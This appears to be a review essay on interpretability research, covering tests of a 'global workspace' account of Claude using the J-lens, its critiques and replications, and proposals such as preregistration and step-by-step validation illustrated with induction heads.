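A smooth response in every layer would have counted against the theory. A jump somewhere else would also have been awkward, because other measurements had already placed the start of the workspace at 38%. The measure did not use the J-lens. However, Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Janiak and colleagues, which found sharp boundaries of this kind in the middle layers of language models. The jump was therefore predictable without a theory of the brain, and the match in location is more novel. The activation as a whole also jumped, only somewhat more slowly than the J-space, although most of it lies outside the J-space.

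Dehaene and Naccache also predicted interference, meaning that Claude should have trouble holding two concepts in mind at once if the workspace has little room. This prediction seems to have failed, because Claude could represent two concepts even at the same token. Claude did have difficulty holding a concept in mind while solving an arithmetic problem with several steps, though Dehaene and Naccache call the loss of performance moderate. That result does little to favor the workspace theory over others, since almost any system with finite resources does worse on a hard problem when it has something else to do.

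The theory did better on capacity. The team first estimated that about 25 J-lens vectors were active at a time, whereas most estimates for human working memory are three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache suggested that the count was inflated because several words can describe one idea. This could have been an excuse, but it was testable. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point across all its layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words Claude had not read yet. Many active vectors can therefore represent one idea.

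The delay test adapts an experiment on learning. When two stimuli overlap in time, people and animals can learn that one signals the other without being aware of the connection. Dehaene and Naccache say that learning across a gap of a second or two requires awareness. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of other words in between. For example, "violin" might always lead to "river". Removing the J-space should do more harm when the gap is longer.

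In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired completion at longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. Equal harm at every gap would have counted against the theory. But longer gaps may make the task harder, and damage to a network often shows up first on hard tasks. To rule this out, researchers could compare long and short gaps that are equally difficult for the intact model, or remove random directions of the same size.

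The last of these tests compares naming a concept with avoiding it. Claude read a passage that implied a concept, for example by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It was then told either to name the country or to name a different one. The researchers removed the J-lens vector for "France", either early or late in the workspace layers. Late removal made Claude less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Early removal hardly affected Claude's ability to name the country, but it made Claude say "France" about five times as often when told to name a different one.

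This is the best evidence from the exchange. The J-lens selects the vector for "France" because, on average, it makes the model more likely to say "France". Removing that vector in the early workspace layers made the model say "France" more often when it was supposed to say something else. If these vectors only promoted words, removing one should have had the opposite effect. Global workspace theory predicts that deliberate avoidance needs the workspace, but it does not specify which layers of a transformer should matter. The result also comes from only one type of task.

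Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether the J-space registers errors. They point out that "damn" and other words related to failure appear there, for instance after Claude fails to suppress a thought. Gurnee and colleagues are more careful. They say they have not shown that the failure causes these words, and the instruction to suppress the thought might produce them by itself.

Dehaene and Naccache asked for most of these tests before they knew the results, which is better than finding a theory to match known results. But the people who had made the claim designed and ran the experiments, chose the layers and measures, and decided what to add to their paper. Neither text indicates that they preregistered the tests. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the original computations, because the weights of the Claude models are not public.

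### France, Paris and a second model

Outsiders can try the same methods on open models. Before doing so, Nanda considered another explanation for the swaps on questions with a middle step. Take the question of which city is the capital of the country that makes champagne. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, then the following sums hold:

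France + capital = Paris

China + capital = Beijing

Replacing "France" with "China" would then turn Paris into Beijing even if the network never computed the country first. In a simpler version of the idea, "France" and "Paris" have such similar directions that editing one partly edits the other.

Gurnee and colleagues had tested for this by swapping either the middle step or the final answer in different layers. If swapping the middle step worked only because it carried some of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The middle-step swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Nanda accepts that this makes the rival explanation unlikely for Claude.

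His team then repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They calculated the lens from 25 short texts, which Anthropic's comparisons suggest is enough.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing the concept the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Unspoken English words during tasks in other languages | Replicated, including the swaps |
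| Questions with an unspoken middle step | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes | Did not replicate |
| Arithmetic with several steps | Did not replicate |
| Distinct bands of layers | Similar pattern, but less clean |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated, which seems generous for the claim about reasoning. Of the three experiments that tested it most directly, two failed and the third did not rule out the France and Paris explanation. He suggests that the questions, which used related pairs of words, were too easy, and that the failures could be due to mistakes by his team or a weaker model. These suggestions are reasonable but remain guesses until someone tries harder questions or a more capable open model. The results for other languages are better evidence that the lens finds something real in a model that Anthropic did not train.

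Nanda says the workspace hypothesis seemed to make useful predictions about the J-lens, but he warns that "it's easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis". He also distrusts experiments in which the edited model writes a long answer. For instance, removing the vectors for "fake" and "test" may simply stop the model from writing those words, which would change everything it writes afterwards.

### When the theory and the test share a source

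The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. He objects that the theory and its test both depend on what the model can report. Scientists usually find out whether people are conscious of something by asking them. If a theory defines conscious information as information that is ready for report, the evidence will always match its predictions, so no experiment can refute it.

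Hoel thinks the other properties of the J-space add little new, because information that a system can report will naturally be available for reasoning too. He notes that the logit lens, an older and simpler tool, also finds much of the same structure. It applies the model's last step directly to an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last.

The objection is strong against using the J-space to detect consciousness, but weaker against the structural claim, which predicts that tasks will differ in ways that the definition of the J-lens does not imply. Claude could have continued the Spanish passage in French, and removing "France" in the early layers could have made the word easier to avoid. Hoel's point about the logit lens also helps the claim in one way, because it means the findings do not depend on a single tool, though both tools work backwards from the model's output.

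Hoel is more convincing on broadcasting. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next layer's MLP amplifies J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions, and they take this as a sign of a broadcast. In an invited commentary, Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, raise a doubt similar to Hoel's. The J-lens probably selects directions that have large effects inside the model, so finding such effects may be a form of double dipping. The comparison directions included the outputs of single neurons, which nobody had selected for influence. A fairer comparison would use directions that affect the final layer just as strongly but correspond to no word.

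An experiment on attention heads partly avoids the problem. The team disabled the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that seemed best at copying J-lens vectors from one position to another. The rate at which Claude could report a concept planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower the rate. Disabling the selected heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads, so the damage was fairly specific.

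Hoel also questions where the workspace ends. Gurnee and colleagues divide the model into early "sensory" layers, a workspace in the middle, and final "motor" layers that prepare the next token. In the motor layers, the J-lens mostly shows the word the model is about to produce. That representation is clearly ready for report, but the researchers exclude it from the workspace. They concede that their judgement about this boundary was "somewhat post-hoc" and that they have no principled definition of the difference. The boundary between the sensory layers and the workspace has stronger support, because the experiment with blended countries found a change at the same depth without using the lens.

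The division into three parts rests largely on a comparison of the J-lens vectors in different layers. Two layers count as similar if the same pairs of words have similar vectors in both, so that "dog" is near "cat" and far from "tax" in each. For Sonnet 4.5, a chart of these similarities shows three distinct blocks. Hoel regards this as one of the few findings not built into the method, because the researchers calculate the lens separately for each layer.

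Hoel then describes an informal run on a range of open models by someone at the AI company Prime Intellect, who apparently used Anthropic's published code. The sharp blocks did not appear. Hoel stresses that this was not an exact replication and that he does not want to rely on it heavily. But Nanda's team also found blurred bands in Qwen, about four or five of them. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that examining only 25 layers makes them look sharper than they are.

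If the workspace theory requires three distinct stages, the paper's title claims too much about language models in general. If it doesn't, the theory loses one of its riskier predictions, and that prediction's success in Sonnet 4.5 should count for less. An exact replication might still find the blocks in other models.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that the phrase "global workspace" can cover. The weakest is that some representations in these models are available for both report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what happens next. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace as the theory describes it, receiving information from specialised modules and broadcasting it back to all of them.

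They find strong support for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. The third is harder to support because a transformer has no obvious modules and none of the feedback loops that sustain the workspace in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both points and treat them as differences in architecture. That is fair, since a theory about brains has to change a little to apply to anything else. But it means they count the similarities as evidence for the theory without counting some of the differences as evidence against it.

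The second claim is easier to test. Butlin and colleagues would find it more convincing if attention heads carried most of the J-space accurately. The published scores are averages, so the heads may transmit only fragments of it. They would also want to know how information enters the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet explain. Without that explanation, it remains possible that the steps of a sum and the planned end of a rhyme become reportable by separate routes and have little in common except that the model's vocabulary contains a word for each.

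## Proposed rules for what an interpretability theory must predict

There is no sign that anyone fixed the measures or pass marks for Dehaene and Naccache's tests of Claude in advance. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several stricter rules. Some would require researchers to register predictions, others would require them to state assumptions or check every step of an explanation, and one would keep published claims under permanent public review. The rules differ most in what they would require after someone challenges a claim. Induction heads are a good example, because one claim about them has held up well and a broader one has not.

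### Four predictions about induction heads

An induction head, like the four in the name-completion circuit, continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. If a text includes the tokens "tax moon green" and, much later, "tax moon" again, the head predicts "green" as the next token. The mechanism has two steps.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head marks "green" with the information that "moon" came just before it.
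2. At the second "moon", the induction head finds the position with that mark, attends to "green", and raises its score as the next token.

The structural claim that transformers use such heads to continue repeated sequences leads to at least four predictions, each of which could fail.

| Where to look | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, repeated once | The model predicts the second copy far better than the first | The second copy is no easier than the first |
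| Ablation | Removing the induction heads ruins predictions for the second copy but not the first | Removing the same number of other heads does as much damage |
| Training | The model starts to continue repeats when the heads form | It continues repeats well before any such head exists |
| A model nobody has examined | Heads found by the same rule have the same effect | The model continues repeats but has no such heads |

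Random tokens are useful because neither grammar nor general knowledge helps to predict them. If the vocabulary has 50,000 equally likely tokens, a model can do no better on the first copy than to give each one a probability of 1/50,000. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so here it is ln 50,000, or about 10.8. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 on the second copy, its loss is about 0.1.

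Researchers usually find induction heads by running the model on repeated random tokens and looking for heads that attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. That attention pattern therefore can't count as evidence for the claim, but the effect of ablating the heads can. Backup heads might hide this effect, as they did for name completion, so a good prediction would specify in advance which heads the researcher will remove together.

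In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The team measured this by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. One-layer transformers, which cannot carry out the two steps an induction head needs, did not improve suddenly. When the team changed the attention mechanism so that one layer was enough, one-layer models improved suddenly too. This is some of their best evidence, because it is hard to see why the change would have helped if the two-step mechanism were not responsible.

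*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) calls induction heads a success story for research on training. It criticizes most work on circuits for studying a single model, often at a single point in training, so that nobody knows whether a circuit found in GPT-2 small also exists in the next larger GPT-2.

### The challenge to the broader claim

Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its prompt without changes to its weights. They had strong evidence from ablation in small models, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

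An attention head that only copies from the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" cannot supply the answer, "small", because that word isn't in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads, which copy from earlier text, with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task the examples share, such as giving opposites. They removed heads of each type from 12 language models and found that learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

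The timing found in 2022 therefore fits both accounts. In-context learning could improve when induction heads form because those heads perform it, or because some of them later develop into the heads that perform it. The disagreement may also be partly about what to measure, since accuracy on tasks with a few examples is different from a fall in loss over a long text.

A defender of the broader claim could not answer Yin and Steinhardt by rerunning the repeated-token tests. The heads would pass again, but Yin and Steinhardt did not dispute that result.

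### Registering predictions first

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a procedure with three stages, Predict-Intervene-Validate.

1. Derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it before generating any test data, and test it blind on new models.
2. Change the mechanism inside the network by different amounts, with controls, and report the size of the effects and anything else that might explain them.
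3. Test whether the claim also holds under conditions unlike the original ones, without adjusting any settings.

The defender might register a prediction that removing induction heads will lower accuracy on few-example tasks by at least 20 percentage points more than removing the same number of function-vector heads. Before testing, the defender would also have to specify how to classify a head that does both jobs. The defender would then test models nobody had examined, remove the heads a few at a time, and use the same cutoffs when repeating the experiment on new kinds of task.

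Bugaud tried the procedure on Elman networks, a simple older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. The claim was about internal dimensions that stay the same whatever the input. On 300 new networks, 97.8% of the cases that the registered test flagged were correct, and the test found 92.0% of the true cases. Altering the weights broke the proposed mechanism in all 393 attempts, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Bugaud also considered 15 candidate hypotheses, and the registered thresholds ruled out 13 of them. The procedure is much harder to apply to large language models, because nobody can train 300 of them for a test.

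*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) gives a fuller record of what registration does in practice. Li and Sreedhar trained small language models on web text. By step 925 of training, one model continued phrases like "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he" 94% of the time. By step 3,500 it almost never did, although the training text still contained examples of the rule. Their explanation was that the model could still handle such sentences, but a general preference for "he" had overtaken the rule.

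The researchers recorded every confirmatory threshold and prediction in a dated file before reading the relevant data. Of 42 predictions, 22 passed and 12 failed. They left the other eight unscored because a measure or an experiment had failed a preregistered check. One of the eight would have passed without the check, so the checks did not exclude only failures. The researchers had also named seven results that would refute their claims, and two of these occurred. In one, a model trained on web text reached 77% on the rule, although they had expected every such model to end below 50%.

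All three of the predictions they could score about destroying the rule were correct. They replaced "she" with "he" after girls' names in a growing share of cases, and the rule weakened in the expected order over all four levels. Four results would fall into a given order by luck once in 24 times, which is not very impressive, so they put more weight on having registered the direction and the threshold beforehand. Of their predictions about restoring the rule, three passed and three failed.

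The study is less helpful as a test of structural claims, because its registered measure of mechanism compares the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word, which are part of the model's output. The authors also looked inside the models and found that, where the rule survived, a single attention head in the last layer was responsible for most of the effect. They label that analysis exploratory, so it has no registered verdict.

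### What registration cannot repair

A registered claim can still be too vague to fail. "Induction heads are important for in-context learning" would fit almost any result in which removing them did some harm. Li and Sreedhar had a similar problem with their theory that a rule survives when the evidence for it outweighs the competing habit. They registered two rankings that followed from the theory, and both failed. But they had said the theory would be refuted if the two rules with the least support survived while the two with the most support collapsed, which is a much more extreme result. That did not happen, and they still say the qualitative theory survives.

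They partly blame their counting procedure, which missed every girl's name in the web text. This explanation could be an excuse, like Hall's adjusted exponent for gravity, but they have registered a stricter version of the theory for a later test. They have also trained models for a replication and have not yet looked at the results.

*Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* (2023) calls pre-registration "no silver bullet" but expresses cautious optimism that it can make estimates of predictive performance more reliable. A plan has to cover the analysis as well as the prediction, because evidence for circuits does not survive reasonable variations in analysis, according to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026). The plan should also say when to stop collecting data, since a researcher who keeps adding prompts until a result looks significant will find too many false positives. *Certified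 Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes "anytime-valid" tests for causal claims. The stated error rate of these tests holds no matter when the researcher stops.

Exploratory work needs freedom, and registration restricts it only if journals or reviewers refuse to accept unregistered findings. Li and Sreedhar report their unregistered findings alongside the registered results. Nanda could not have registered his discovery of the labels "mine" and "theirs" in advance, but he could have registered the edits to the board that came next.

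### Pass marks that a network cannot miss

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical pass marks before analysing a small transformer that checks whether brackets match. McCann had written a full description of how the network works, and it had to meet these standards:

- Its outputs differ from the network's by less than 0.0001 on a standard measure.
- Its weights differ by less than 0.001, after allowing for differences that don't affect behaviour.
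- The predicted effects of patching each component correlate with the measured effects at above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match.
- The predicted effects of ablating each component meet the same standard.

The description failed the test on outputs, where the difference was 1.74 times the limit. It passed the other three tests, but it could hardly have failed them. McCann had built it from the network's own weights, so the weights matched automatically. The planned method for predicting patching effects had failed, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five networks. McCann replaced it with a method that, by a mathematical identity, calculates the effect it is meant to predict, and the correlations rose above 0.9995.

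McCann explains all this and tells readers not to treat these passes as evidence that the description captures the mechanism. Fixing a threshold does little if the researcher can still change what it applies to, so these tests were not severe in Mayo's sense.

The marks became harder to meet when McCann used one network to predict the effects of changing components in others, trained from different starting weights. The correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69. McCann proposed that the networks hold the same information in rotated coordinates, so that one might store a quantity as (3, 0) and another as (0, 3). After a single fitted rotation, a sparse autoencoder from one network worked almost as well on another. This was also true of nine small Pythia models, which are better evidence for the idea because they played no part in the bracket experiments.

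If McCann is right, a direction found in one model will usually mean something else in another. A prediction about induction heads in an unseen model therefore has to include a rule for finding them, such as selecting heads by their attention on repeated random tokens.

### Checking every step

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) treat an explanation as a program whose steps correspond to parts of the network. The program for induction heads would have two steps. The first marks each token with the one before it, and the second finds the token whose mark matches the current token and copies it. Palumbo and colleagues propose four axioms, each of which may fail on only a small share of inputs, ε.

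1. After any step, the program's result matches what the researcher reads from the network at that point.
2. Each step on its own gives the right result when it starts from values read from the network.
3. Replacing the network's components with the program, from the start up to any point, leaves the final output unchanged.
4. Replacing any single component with its step leaves the output unchanged.

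Checking the steps one by one is not enough, because errors can add up. If ten steps are each wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as 50%.

The team tried the axioms on a transformer that judges whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They wrote a simple description of what certain neurons detect and a more complicated one. The simple version gave the wrong internal state on about 31% of inputs, compared with 18% for the complicated one. But when the team replaced the real components with each version, the simple one changed the network's answer on about 0.3% of inputs, compared with 1.3% for the complicated one. A test of outputs alone would have favoured the simple version, even though it described the network's internal states less accurately.

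They also tested a well-known 2023 explanation, by Nanda and colleagues, of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The explanation matched on every test input, which gave an upper bound on ε of 0.000335. With no failures in n tests, the 95% bound is

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

so the figure corresponds to about 8,900 inputs. But this result counted two internal values as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When the team instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the bound for one step rose to 1, the worst possible. Palumbo and colleagues accept that the more lenient definition limits how well the axioms can check a network's internal behaviour.

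After Yin and Steinhardt's challenge, this approach would require the defender to write a program for learning from examples. The program would have to show how an induction head gets from "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" to "small", which the broader claim does not specify.

### Stating what an inference assumes

Lin and Liu would require every paper with a causal claim to say so in its abstract and name the method that supports it. The paper would also have to list and number its assumptions, give a test or possible refutation for each, and discuss what follows if they fail. For induction heads, one assumption is that other heads do not compensate when the researcher removes some. Another is that the fall in loss over a long text is a good measure of learning from examples. If the 2022 paper had stated this second assumption prominently, critics might have questioned it sooner.

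Lin and Liu report that none of the ten papers they examined, and none of the 30 in a larger audit, had a section on such assumptions. The larger audit adds little, because its assessors saw only abstracts and basic details, and an abstract would not contain such a section. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately rather than at random, and they do not claim to have measured how common the problem is.

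Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, want researchers to keep returning to five questions, and to ask each time how far the answer depends on the method of measurement:

- Is the neuron, head or circuit the right thing to study?
- Does the network use the information found there?
- What does the component do with it?
- How do the components depend on one another?
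- What stays the same in other models or conditions?

The third question matters because an experiment can show that a component is important without showing what it does. When scientists temporarily silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, its song breaks down at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disrupted other regions, so the immediate effect was poor evidence of what the silenced region did. Similarly, removing an induction head might harm in-context learning because the head also carries information about the task.

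Hu and colleagues do not report testing their principles. The defender would use them to decide which claim to narrow. The experiments on small models showed that certain heads matter for in-context learning, while the broader claim also covers how they contribute.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that many current ones fall short. They imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word could represent "doctor" or "man", and every sentence like those in the training data fits both interpretations. Telling them apart requires a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

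A prediction can succeed for the wrong reason, as the coset theory's did on networks that could not have been using cosets. Bugaud's procedure partly addresses this by requiring controls. It could also require researchers to register what the main rival theory predicts, and to count only the results on which the two theories differ.

### Keeping published claims under review

Lan and colleagues focus more on what happens after a study than on the study itself. They propose a public website where researchers could add replications, negative results and criticisms to any claim at any time. The site would record what each claim depends on and, if an assumption turned out to be false, warn everyone following the claims that relied on it. Yin and Steinhardt's result, for example, would appear next to the broader claim about induction heads.

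Researchers already do some of this, but the results are hard to find. One researcher described in an online comment a retest of the name-completion circuit, which swapped in activations from other inputs wherever this should make no difference if the explanation is right. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, and the researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Lan and colleagues want to preserve such findings and turn the most useful tests into guidelines. They have not yet tried the website, and they acknowledge that it would need many active users.

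They expect the objection that standards will stifle creativity, and reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that researchers should be able to remove any that prove arbitrary. They also worry that passing a checklist could make a study seem more rigorous than it is, so they would treat an audit as only one part of judging it. Lin and Liu expect some authors to fill the new section with stock phrases, so they would have reviewers look for assumptions that could really fail. These replies are sensible, but they rely on reviewers' judgement, and Lin and Liu's own assessors often disagreed over whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions.

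Lan and colleagues give an invented example of a successful audit. A study claims to have found the components a medical model uses to recognise heart attacks. The auditors repeat it with new prompts and get similar results. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, they find that several of the components have little effect on the decision or push it the other way.
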